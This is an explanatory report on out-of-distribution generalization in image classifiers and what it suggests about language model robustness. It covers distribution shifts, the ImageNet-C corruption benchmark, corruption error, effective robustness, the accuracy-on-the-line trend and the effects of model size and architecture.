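# Out-of-distribution generalization in computer vision and what it tells us about the robustness of language models

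## What is out-of-distribution generalization, and why do language researchers look to vision?

Out-of-distribution generalization is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers on data from a different source than its training data. Developers usually test a model on held-back examples from the same collection as the training examples. Such test data are in-distribution (ID). Data from another source are out-of-distribution (OOD), as long as the task and its labels stay the same. Any difference between training and test data is a distribution shift. Accuracy usually falls under a shift, and the generalization gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy.

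*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with training photographs of dogs in front of grass and a test photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", but a classifier that learned to rely on the grass may miss it. The shift can be much subtler. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing classifiers on a new test set for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in computer vision. The researchers built the new set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, but the classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy.

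Sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a piece of writing is positive or negative, are an example from text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained several classifiers on 3,400 film reviews and then tested them on tweets. The accuracy of BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large body of general text, fell from 90.2% on film reviews to 79.3% on tweets. The accuracy of a Bi-LSTM, an older type of network with no prior training, fell from 80.4% to 55.3%, where random guessing would give 50%. The same shift lowered the Bi-LSTM's accuracy by more than twice as much as BERT's.

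Later models showed the same problem. In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, Schmaltz (2025) tested two language models on film reviews and tweets. Neither was at the frontier. Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion. Both models assigned a probability of at least 95% to nearly all their answers. Among those answers, Phi-3.5 was right on 93% of the reviews and 78% of the tweets, while Mixtral was right on 93% of the reviews and 68% of the tweets. Mixtral correctly classified practically every negative tweet but only 35% of the positive ones. Some of that drop in accuracy may come from the prompt, which introduced every text, including the tweets, as a movie review.

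One reason for such losses is spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in general. The simplest classifiers that Kaushik and colleagues trained treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. This works fairly well on film reviews but helps little with tweets. Vision models have the same problem with backgrounds, such as when a classifier recognizes a seagull by the beach behind it.

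Tamang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift using P(X), the distribution of inputs, and P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given an input. Under a covariate shift, P(X) changes between training and testing while P(Y|X) stays fixed, as when the test images show dogs that look different from those in training. Under a semantic shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given a picture of a fox. OOD generalization here means generalization under covariate shift.

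### Natural shifts, corruptions and attacks

Researchers either find shifted test data or make it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural when the test images are unmodified and come from a different dataset. Examples include the remade ImageNet test set and ObjectNet, a test-only collection that shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 categories with ImageNet.

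Natural shifts are realistic, but their effects are hard to explain because several things tend to change at once. The first study of ObjectNet reported a drop in performance of about 40–45% from ImageNet. A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), objected that the original study had run its models on whole cluttered scenes instead of only the object to be recognized. Taori and colleagues accept that the dataset may also have label problems, but note that a substantial drop remains after allowing for them.

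Text researchers can sometimes better control what differs between test sets. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write reading-comprehension questions by the same procedure and varied only the source of the passages: Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit or Amazon product reviews. A difference in scores between those test sets therefore likely comes from the source text, not from the way people wrote the questions.

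A corruption is an artificial change to a test input. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the shared benchmark in vision. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions. The types fall under noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. Text can be corrupted in a similar way with typos. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers took a corpus of machine-written stories with practically no typos and put a single typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words. By raising the percentage, they could make the shift as large as they liked, which no natural dataset allows.

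Adversarial examples are also artificial, but an attacker chooses them to make a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the difference formally. Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its correct label. Corruption robustness is the average, over corruptions c weighted by how often they occur, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability of f(x + δ) = y that an attacker can produce by choosing a change δ below a set size. An average suits corruptions such as fog because nobody chooses them to defeat the classifier, whereas for an attack only the worst case matters. Taori and colleagues group corruptions and adversarial examples together as "synthetic" shifts, but it is safer to treat them separately because tolerating bad weather is a different ability from resisting an attacker.

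### Answering correctly and noticing that an input is strange

"OOD robustness" covers two abilities, which *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) separates. OOD generalization means answering correctly on unfamiliar inputs. OOD detection means identifying an input as unfamiliar, so that the system can abstain or hand over to a person. This report is about generalization, but papers on the two abilities use much the same vocabulary and often the same datasets.

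An early study of detection shows how easy it is to confuse detection with generalization. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) trained a classifier on film reviews, then gave it reviews of other products and used its confidence to measure how familiar each review was. Given one film review and one product review at random, the classifier was less confident about the product review about 95% of the time, which is a very good result for detection. Generalization depends only on whether the classifier judged the product reviews correctly, which this result doesn't measure.

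A system can be excellent at detecting unfamiliar data and useless at generalizing to it. Schmaltz added a component to Phi-3.5 that rejects inputs too unlike the training reviews. It let through about two-thirds of the film reviews and fewer than 2% of the tweets, and the few tweets that passed all received the right label. This is a sound safeguard, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) similarly recommends detection to flag unfamiliar data for closer scrutiny. But somebody who needs the sentiment of tweets gets almost no answers. Rejection is the best response when the cat-and-dog classifier is given a fox, because no available label is right.

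### How a model comes to a task

Most models in this literature learn in two stages, and their weights change in both. The first, pretraining, is general training on a large body of data. BERT, for example, was pretrained on roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The second, fine-tuning, is further training on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative.

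Large language models can also be used without the second stage, fine-tuning. In zero-shot use, the model receives an instruction or a question but no labelled examples of the task. In in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model's weights don't change. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compares fine-tuning with both of these methods, because the method determines how much the model is exposed to one particular dataset and its quirks. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of such a quirk. In one popular dataset, the word "cat" happens to signal that two sentences contradict each other. A model cannot pick up that false clue if "cat" never appears in its fine-tuning data.

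Pretraining makes the term "in-distribution" partly a convention. For a fine-tuned model, it refers to the fine-tuning data. Awadalla and colleagues use it the same way for zero-shot models, which have seen no labelled examples from that dataset, so that all models share a reference point. A more serious problem is that the training data of a model pretrained on much of the web may have included texts very similar to the supposedly unfamiliar test set. *OODBench* (2026) calls the boundary between ID and OOD data "ill-defined" for models that learn from web images and text. The typo experiment in *At the Edge of Understanding* avoided the problem by training a language model from scratch on the clean stories.

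### The recurring tasks

In image classification on ImageNet, a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, and its score is the percentage it gets right. The text studies reuse the same few tasks.

Sentiment analysis is the language task most like image classification, because a model assigns each input one label, usually from a choice of two. Natural shifts are easy to find because people review many kinds of things. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on full-length amateur film reviews and tested them on short excerpts from professional critics, and also did the reverse. In other tests, they trained models on reviews of one restaurant cuisine or Amazon product category and tested them on another.

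In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or is neutral to it. For example, the premise that students are inside a lecture hall implies that they are indoors and contradicts the hypothesis that they are on a soccer field. NLI datasets are known for spurious correlations. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it still labelled 69% of the pairs correctly, about twice what it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. However, accuracy does not always drop when the text comes from a new source. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on sentence pairs from telephone conversations, it scored 81.4% on other telephone pairs and 82.3% on pairs from letters.

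Extractive question answering is reading comprehension in which the answer is a span of the given passage. The usual training set is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, whose passages come from Wikipedia. Exact match, the stricter of its two scores, counts an answer only if it is identical to one that a human gave. The F1 score gives credit for overlap. Precision is the share of the model's words that also appear in the human answer, recall is the share of the human answer's words that the model produced, and

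F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

One question about the newspaper passages that Miller and colleagues used is how many kids Robert F. Kennedy's family had. The reference answer is "11". A model that returns "11 kids" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.67, but its exact-match score is zero. If several people gave reference answers, the score uses the one that matches best. The reported score is the average over all questions, normally on a scale from 0 to 100.

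### How vision became the reference point

Vision researchers had common tests before language researchers did. ImageNet-C and the remade ImageNet test set both appeared in 2019, and anyone with a trained ImageNet classifier could test it on them. Many such classifiers already existed, and in 2020 Taori and colleagues tested 204 of them under 213 conditions, for about a billion predictions in all. Of these models, 78 were standard ones trained on the same ImageNet training set, so the team could measure how ordinary classifiers perform under a shift and compare the others with them. This comparison led to the idea of effective robustness, which is the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy predicts.

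Language research had nothing equivalent. As late as 2022, Awadalla and colleagues complained that the field had no common practice for evaluating robustness, and that new methods were often not tested on any robustness dataset. BOSS, a shared benchmark suite, came in 2023. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), it pairs one ID dataset with three OOD datasets for each of five text tasks, including sentiment analysis, NLI and extractive question answering.

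Some of the borrowing happened through researchers who worked in both fields. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote the ImageNet-C paper and then the 2020 study of seven text datasets. Benjamin Recht and Ludwig Schmidt co-wrote both the 204-model study and the one with the new SQuAD test sets, and Schmidt also worked on the 2022 question-answering study. They carried over whole research designs. Researchers had used the remade ImageNet to check whether years of testing on the same images had inflated the scores, and Miller and colleagues checked the same for SQuAD. They could rerun more than 100 systems because SQuAD's public leaderboard required entrants to upload their models. As in vision, they found no sign of inflation.

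Other comparisons gave more mixed results. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that varied pretraining data helps in text as it does in images, but that larger models narrow the gap in vision and not in text. Awadalla and colleagues tested over 350 question-answering models on 16 datasets, found results broadly analogous to those in vision, and suggested that a shared mechanism might explain them. Liu and colleagues adopted effective robustness as their measure and were more cautious, because what helped on one text task often did nothing on another.

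These comparisons are less controlled than they may appear, because the standard ImageNet classifiers share their training images, whereas language models are usually pretrained on different collections of text. Awadalla and colleagues name this as a limitation of their comparison between architectures.

Researchers in both fields ask whether a model generalizes better out of distribution if it is larger, has a different architecture (the design of the network), or is trained on more data or more varied data. In question answering, model sizes range from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Architectures range from AlexNet to its successors in vision, and from the Bi-LSTM to BERT and the GPT models in text. Published models seldom differ in only one of these respects. RoBERTa, for example, held up better on unfamiliar text than its predecessor BERT, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe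 its larger pretraining set as only "one of the largest differences" between the two.

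## How is robustness measured, and how does the measure change the answer?

Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical image classifiers to show that "more robust" can mean either more accurate under a shift or less affected by it. Model A scores 80% on an ordinary test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate under the shift, but its accuracy falls by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for A. B is the better choice for labeling shifted images, but A is more useful for studying what helps a classifier withstand the shift.

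### Gaps and corruption errors

The simplest measure of lost accuracy is the generalization gap, acc₁(f) − acc₂(f), where acc₁(f) and acc₂(f) are the ID and OOD accuracy of a model f. A large gap reflects a flaw in the model only if the shifted test set is not inherently harder. If half the new photographs had wrong labels, even a perfect classifier would show a gap. Taori and colleagues therefore chose natural shifts whose labels people had thoroughly checked. They also cite an experiment in which humans were about equally accurate on the original ImageNet test set and the recreated one, so a classifier could in principle do the same.

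ImageNet-C needs a further step, because it gives 75 error rates per model, one for each type and severity of corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich condense them into one number. Let E(f, c, s) be the share of images that model f gets wrong under corruption type c at severity s. The corruption error for that type is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s),

where the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. The division adjusts for difficulty, since fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. AlexNet, an early and fairly weak network, scores 100% by definition, and a lower mCE is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any other baseline would have served.

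The mCE includes the mistakes that a model would have made on clean images anyway. To isolate the damage from the corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error rate on both sides:

relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

The average over the 15 types is the relative mCE. The mCE and the relative mCE can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose that AlexNet misclassifies 40% of clean images and, on average over the severities, 80% of foggy ones. Classifier A has error rates of 30% and 60%, and classifier B has 20% and 56%. B has the lower corruption error (70% against 75%) but the higher relative corruption error (90% against 75%), because fog adds 36 points to its error rate and only 30 to A's. The two measures also diverged for real networks. The mCE fell clearly from AlexNet to the later ResNets, but Hendrycks and Dietterich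 found negligible changes in relative robustness.

Because a rise in error equals a fall in accuracy, relative corruption error is a model's generalization gap divided by AlexNet's. Like any gap, it has the weakness that its size depends on how accurate the model was to begin with.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness avoids this weakness because it compares a model only with ordinary models of the same ID accuracy. If β(x) is the OOD accuracy that Taori and colleagues expect from an ordinary model with ID accuracy x, then

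ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

An ordinary model has a ρ of about zero, however large its gap.

To find β, the team used only its standard models, which had no special robustness training. They converted each model's two accuracies to a logit scale, fitted a straight line through the resulting points, and converted the line's predictions back into accuracies. The logit of an accuracy p is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

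the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Some researchers use the probit instead, Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The two curves have a similar shape.

Both scales stretch the range near 0% and 100%. On the logit scale, going from 90% to 95% is a larger step than going from 50% to 60%, which is reasonable because the first change halves the number of errors. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on the raw scale would eventually predict impossible scores. The main argument for the conversion is empirical, because the points lie much closer to a straight line after it.

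Suppose, purely for illustration, that ordinary models follow the baseline

logit(acc₂) = logit(acc₁) − 0.5.

Subtracting 0.5 from the logit multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 0.61. Model A, at 80%, has four right answers for each wrong one on the ordinary test set. The baseline lowers this to 2.43 to one, or 70.8%. A actually scored 75%, so its effective robustness is +4.2 points. Model B, at 90%, has nine right answers for each wrong one, which the baseline lowers to 5.46 to one, or 84.5%. B scored 76%, so its effective robustness is −8.5 points.

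| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap (points) | OOD/ID ratio | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 | 0.94 | +4.2 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 | 0.84 | −8.5 |
| Ordinary model | 80% | 70.8% | 9.2 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Ordinary model | 90% | 84.5% | 5.5 | 0.94 | 0 |

The two ordinary models lie exactly on the baseline, yet the more accurate one has a much smaller gap. A researcher who looked only at gaps would wrongly conclude that it was also more robust. Under a severe shift, the more accurate model can instead look less robust. If the baseline subtracted 2 instead of 0.5, an ordinary model's gap would grow from 38 points at 50% ID accuracy to 46 points at 70%.

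Dividing OOD by ID accuracy does not solve the problem either. In the table, model A has almost the same ratio as the ordinary model at 90%, although only A beats its baseline. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) nevertheless calls this ratio "effective robustness". It notes that the ratio and ρ rank models in the same order when their ID accuracies match, but can rank them differently otherwise. In its own check, models trained to imitate another model kept gaining OOD accuracy during training, but by less than their ID gains predicted, so their effective robustness in the original sense fell.

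The choice of measure also affects what researchers conclude about model size. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image shifts that vary continuously in strength, found that larger models lost less accuracy. The paper then computed the partial correlation between model size and OOD accuracy, which removes the effect of ID accuracy. For one family of vision models, DeiT3, it was −0.36, meaning that at equal ID accuracy the larger models tended to do slightly worse under the shifts. The paper attributed the larger models' advantage to their better ID accuracy rather than their number of parameters.

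### Why effective robustness is not enough

A model's effective robustness can rise even as its accuracy falls on both the ID and OOD test sets. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes an easy way to cause this by replacing some of a classifier's answers with random guesses. A ten-class classifier on the invented baseline, with 90% ID and 84.5% OOD accuracy, would score 50% and 47.3% if it guessed half the time. The baseline OOD accuracy for a model with 50% ID accuracy is 37.8%, so the classifier's effective robustness would rise from zero to 9.5 points.

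Taori and colleagues guard against this with a second quantity, relative robustness. If f′ is a version of model f with some robustness treatment, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

For the guessing classifier τ is about −37 points. A useful treatment has to make both ρ and τ positive.

The choice of measure also affects how we judge real methods such as adversarial training, which prepares a classifier for attacks by training it on images altered to fool it. Taori and colleagues tested such classifiers on video frames, comparing accuracy on one frame with accuracy on the worst of the nearly identical frames around it. On one of two video datasets, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points, but the average τ, computed for ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 points. The negative τ means that networks without adversarial training were still more accurate, even on the worst frames.

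### The linear trend in vision

Effective robustness is useful only if ordinary models follow a clear trend. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 78 standard models, 86 with some robustness treatment, and 30 trained on substantially more data. They evaluated the models on seven natural shifts, 38 types of corruption at various strengths, images redrawn in other artistic styles, and adversarial attacks. When a shifted dataset had only some of ImageNet's categories, they computed ID accuracy on those categories alone so that it was comparable with accuracy on the shifted dataset.

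The standard models lay close to a line. One measure of fit is r², the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for, which is at most 1. It was 1.00 for the remade ImageNet test set (ImageNetV2), 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. The researchers attribute the weakest fit mainly to categories that matched ImageNet's poorly.

One dataset, ImageNet-A, produced a bent line because it contains only photographs that one particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that point, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how its accuracy compares with that of the network used to filter the images, and a single straight baseline would give misleading values of ρ.

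Miller and colleagues used more than 3,000 trained models to test how widely the trend holds. Much of their work used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The table gives some of their results.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A remake of its test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with images from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
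| ImageNet | The remade test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated images of household objects | Changed lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations | 0.881 with pretraining, 0.536 without |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with uniform Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, all the models followed the same line, from modern neural networks to much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. The researchers also changed the models' size and settings, stopped training at different points, and used as little as 1% of the training images. Each change only moved a model along the line. They conjecture that, for models with ordinary training, ID accuracy determines OOD accuracy to within about one percentage point on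 shifts such as the one to a remade CIFAR-10 test set.

Earlier theory only put an upper limit on the difference between ID and OOD accuracy, which depends on how far apart the two distributions are. OOD accuracy could be anything within that limit. When models instead fall close to a line well below equality, the loss is large but predictable. Where this holds, someone choosing among ordinary models can pick the one with the best ID score and expect it to be the best under the shift too.

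The table also shows that "linear trend" covers different degrees of regularity. For wildlife models without pretraining, the line leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. There is no usable line for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for tumours. Models that were 95% accurate on the hospitals they were trained on ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Heavily altering the training images narrowed the spread but did not eliminate it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relationship tighter. *Robustness in Large Language Models* lists irregular patterns for text as well, including V-shaped and piecewise linear ones.

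### A Gaussian account of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which the line appears. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, equally common. An input x is a list of d numbers, normally distributed around μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and answers with the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is

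acc₁ = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

The fraction in brackets is a signal-to-noise ratio, meaning how far the classifier separates the classes divided by how much the inputs scatter. The probit of the accuracy equals this ratio.

The shift then changes the data in three ways. It multiplies the distance between the classes by α, multiplies the scatter by γ, and moves the class centres by an amount β (here just a number, not the baseline) in a random direction Δ. Putting the new values into the formula gives

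Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term depends on the classifier, but its typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. It is tiny when d is large because a random direction is then almost at right angles to any fixed one. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 80% ID accuracy would get about 72% under the shift, and one with 90% would get about 82%.

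Real images don't follow the model's two Gaussian distributions, but the model is useful because it suggests when the linear relationship should fail. The derivation assumes that the shift preserves the overall shape of the data's scatter. Image data vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding equal noise in every direction changes that shape. This could explain the poor linear fit for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by making noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The result is good evidence for this part of the account, but it doesn't explain why the fit is so close for fog, which also alters the images artificially.

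The derivation also assumes that Δ is independent of the classifier. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction that reduces accuracy most, so adversarial accuracy need not follow the line. If pretraining data contain information about the shift, the assumption can also fail, and the model may end up above the line.

### One baseline or several

Because of this last possibility, the choice of baseline models matters. When Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 without training them on it, the results formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) reports two lines on each of four shifted versions of ImageNet, one for models trained only on images and another for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The vision-language models can have lower ID accuracy and still generalize better.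 A high ρ relative to image-only models may therefore be typical of all vision-language models, so it is little help in comparing one with another.

A baseline also needs models that differ enough in accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* uses 24 models with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%. This narrow range leaves the slope uncertain, so the paper treats its fitted line only as a sensitivity check. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers publish both ID and OOD accuracies and a scatter plot of comparable models. Readers can then see how much a claimed gain depends on the line.

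### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

A weak trend between ID and OOD accuracy makes effective robustness imprecise. A negative trend would be worse, because the model with the best ID score would then be a poor choice for the shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced a negative trend by combining wrong training labels with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task.

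In one of their experiments, networks learned to sort handwritten digits into those below five and the rest. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, then corrupted some of the labels. They trained each network until it fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When few training labels were wrong, networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, but when many were wrong, networks with higher ID accuracy did worse on the OOD test.

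They repeated the test on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label, adding label noise with a probability of 0.5 and training more than 400 models. The correlation was again negative for models that had memorized the noisy data. It was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when early stopping or other limits kept the models from memorizing everything.

This happens because a model cannot learn a wrong label from the features that truly determine the class, so it has to use irrelevant details of that example and gives weight to many nuisance features. Each weight may be small, but the effects can add up. Suppose that k such features have a weight of at least w each, and that the shift reduces the model's margin on a correctly classified input by an average of s per unit of weight. The margin then falls by at least k × w × s, and if that exceeds the original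 margin, the answer will probably flip. More data may not help, because at the same rate of wrong labels, a larger dataset has more of them to memorize. In the team's simulations with a linear model, larger noisy datasets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

These experiments deliberately combine heavy label noise, a planted spurious correlation and complete memorization, so they show that the trend can reverse, but not that it often does. Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2023 that some real datasets also depart from the positive trend when a more varied set of models is tested, according to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

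Salaudeen and colleagues took benchmarks on which ID and OOD accuracy are positively correlated overall and looked for groups of OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. For each benchmark, they trained hundreds or thousands of models, recorded which OOD examples each one got right, and used an optimization procedure to search for such a group. In a chest X-ray dataset from a hospital system absent from the training data, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000. Patients with certain conditions around the lungs were more common in that group. The largest group with a reversed correlation made up about half of a dataset of online comments, but only 6% of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

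A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, so the researchers measured the correlation on models that they had not used in the search. It stayed negative, though it was weaker when the two sets of models had different architectures. Random groups of images kept the positive trend. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so hard or mislabelled images alone do not explain the result. A correlation for a group's average accuracy can be negative even if many of its members contribute nothing to it, so the group size of 55,000 is not a count of patients whom better models fail. The preprint's claim that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of pooling different examples was also softened to ["can be"]() in the published abstract.

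Pooling accuracy across classes can similarly hide poor performance on rare ones. If 95% of comments are harmless, a model that labels every comment harmless is 95% accurate. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies distribution shifts in tabular data, therefore uses the macro F1 score to plot ID against OOD performance. This score averages the F1 scores of the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

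Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the strong positive trend between ID and OOD accuracy reflects which shifts researchers have chosen to test as much as how models generalize. Many researchers use OOD benchmarks to find out whether a model relies on spurious correlations. If a shift broke such a correlation, models that relied on it would gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy, and the trend would disappear. Yet most of the leading datasets the team examined still show the trend. The team suggests looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations in the data.

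If only the average score matters, a correlation that still helps on average in new data is arguably not spurious. But the average is a poor guide for a hospital whose patients mostly resemble the group on which the better-scoring models do worse.

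## Do larger models and newer architectures make image classifiers more robust?

Newer image classifiers make fewer mistakes on shifted images than older ones, but they also make fewer mistakes on ordinary images. A larger size or newer architecture therefore improves robustness only if it raises accuracy on shifted images by more than the gain in ID accuracy predicts. Both give this extra improvement on many corruptions, but little of it on most of the natural shifts researchers have tested.

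### The corruptions in ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from problems that commonly affect photographs and image files.

| Group | Types of corruption |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
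| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The five severity levels range from negligible to extreme. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images, so each foggy image has its own pattern of fog, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these 15 types, because a network trained on them would appear more robust to new corruptions than it is. They provide four other types, including speckle noise and mud-like spatter, for tuning a method before the final test.

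The mCE adjusts for large differences in difficulty between types of corruption. Averaged over the severities, AlexNet's error rate is 56.5% with altered brightness and 92.3% with impulse noise.

### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. All the networks in the table are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across an image to detect patterns. Every name except AlexNet includes the network's number of layers.

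| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the clean error rate nearly halved and the mCE fell to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0. ResNet-50 classifies many more corrupted images correctly than AlexNet, but corruption lowers both models' accuracy by about the same amount.

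The average doesn't show how much the results vary between corruptions. Elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the image, adds about 21 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate and 31 to ResNet-50's. Changing the brightness adds 13 points for AlexNet and only about 8 for ResNet-50.

A low relative mCE is also harder for an accurate network to achieve. AlexNet gets so many clean images wrong that noise can raise its error rate by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76. So a flat relative mCE doesn't prove that the newer design added no robustness. The lower values for the DenseNets and ResNeXts are also more impressive, since those networks had about as much accuracy to lose as ResNet-50.

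### Larger networks under corruption

A DenseNet passes the output of each layer to all later layers in the same block. DenseNet-121 has a lower mean corruption error (mCE) than ResNet-50 even though it is less accurate on clean images, so clean accuracy cannot explain its advantage on corrupted images.

Within both families, the larger network did better still. Going from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161 lowered the clean error by 2.7 points, the mCE by 7.0 and the relative mCE by 8.2. Going from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 lowered them by 1.9, 6.0 and 8.5. The larger networks were more accurate on clean images and also lost less accuracy on corrupted ones.

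In the table, relative mCE hardly changed from VGG-11 to VGG-19 or from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50. Much deeper ResNets do improve. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020) reports an mCE of 69.3 for ResNet-152. The paper's results for each corruption, combined with AlexNet's error rates, give ResNet-152 a relative mCE of about 94, compared with 105 for ResNet-50.

They also trained ResNets of 50, 152 and 500 layers with different software from the main experiments, and the mCE fell from 80.6 to 74.0 to 68.5. This is good evidence that size improves robustness, because all three networks came from the same codebase. Training can also matter a lot, since the 50-layer and 152-layer networks both scored 4 to 5 points worse than the versions in the main experiments. Comparing a ResNet-152 from one codebase with a ResNet-50 from the other could therefore make the effect of size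 look less than half as large as it is, or nearly twice as large.

Although simpler models often generalize better, Hendrycks and Dietterich did not find that small networks were more robust. They tested CondenseNets, which save computation by removing many of the network's connections. A CondenseNet with a clean error of 26.3% had an mCE of 80.8, much worse than DenseNet-121 at nearly the same accuracy. A more heavily pruned version had a clean error of 28.9% and an mCE of 84.6.

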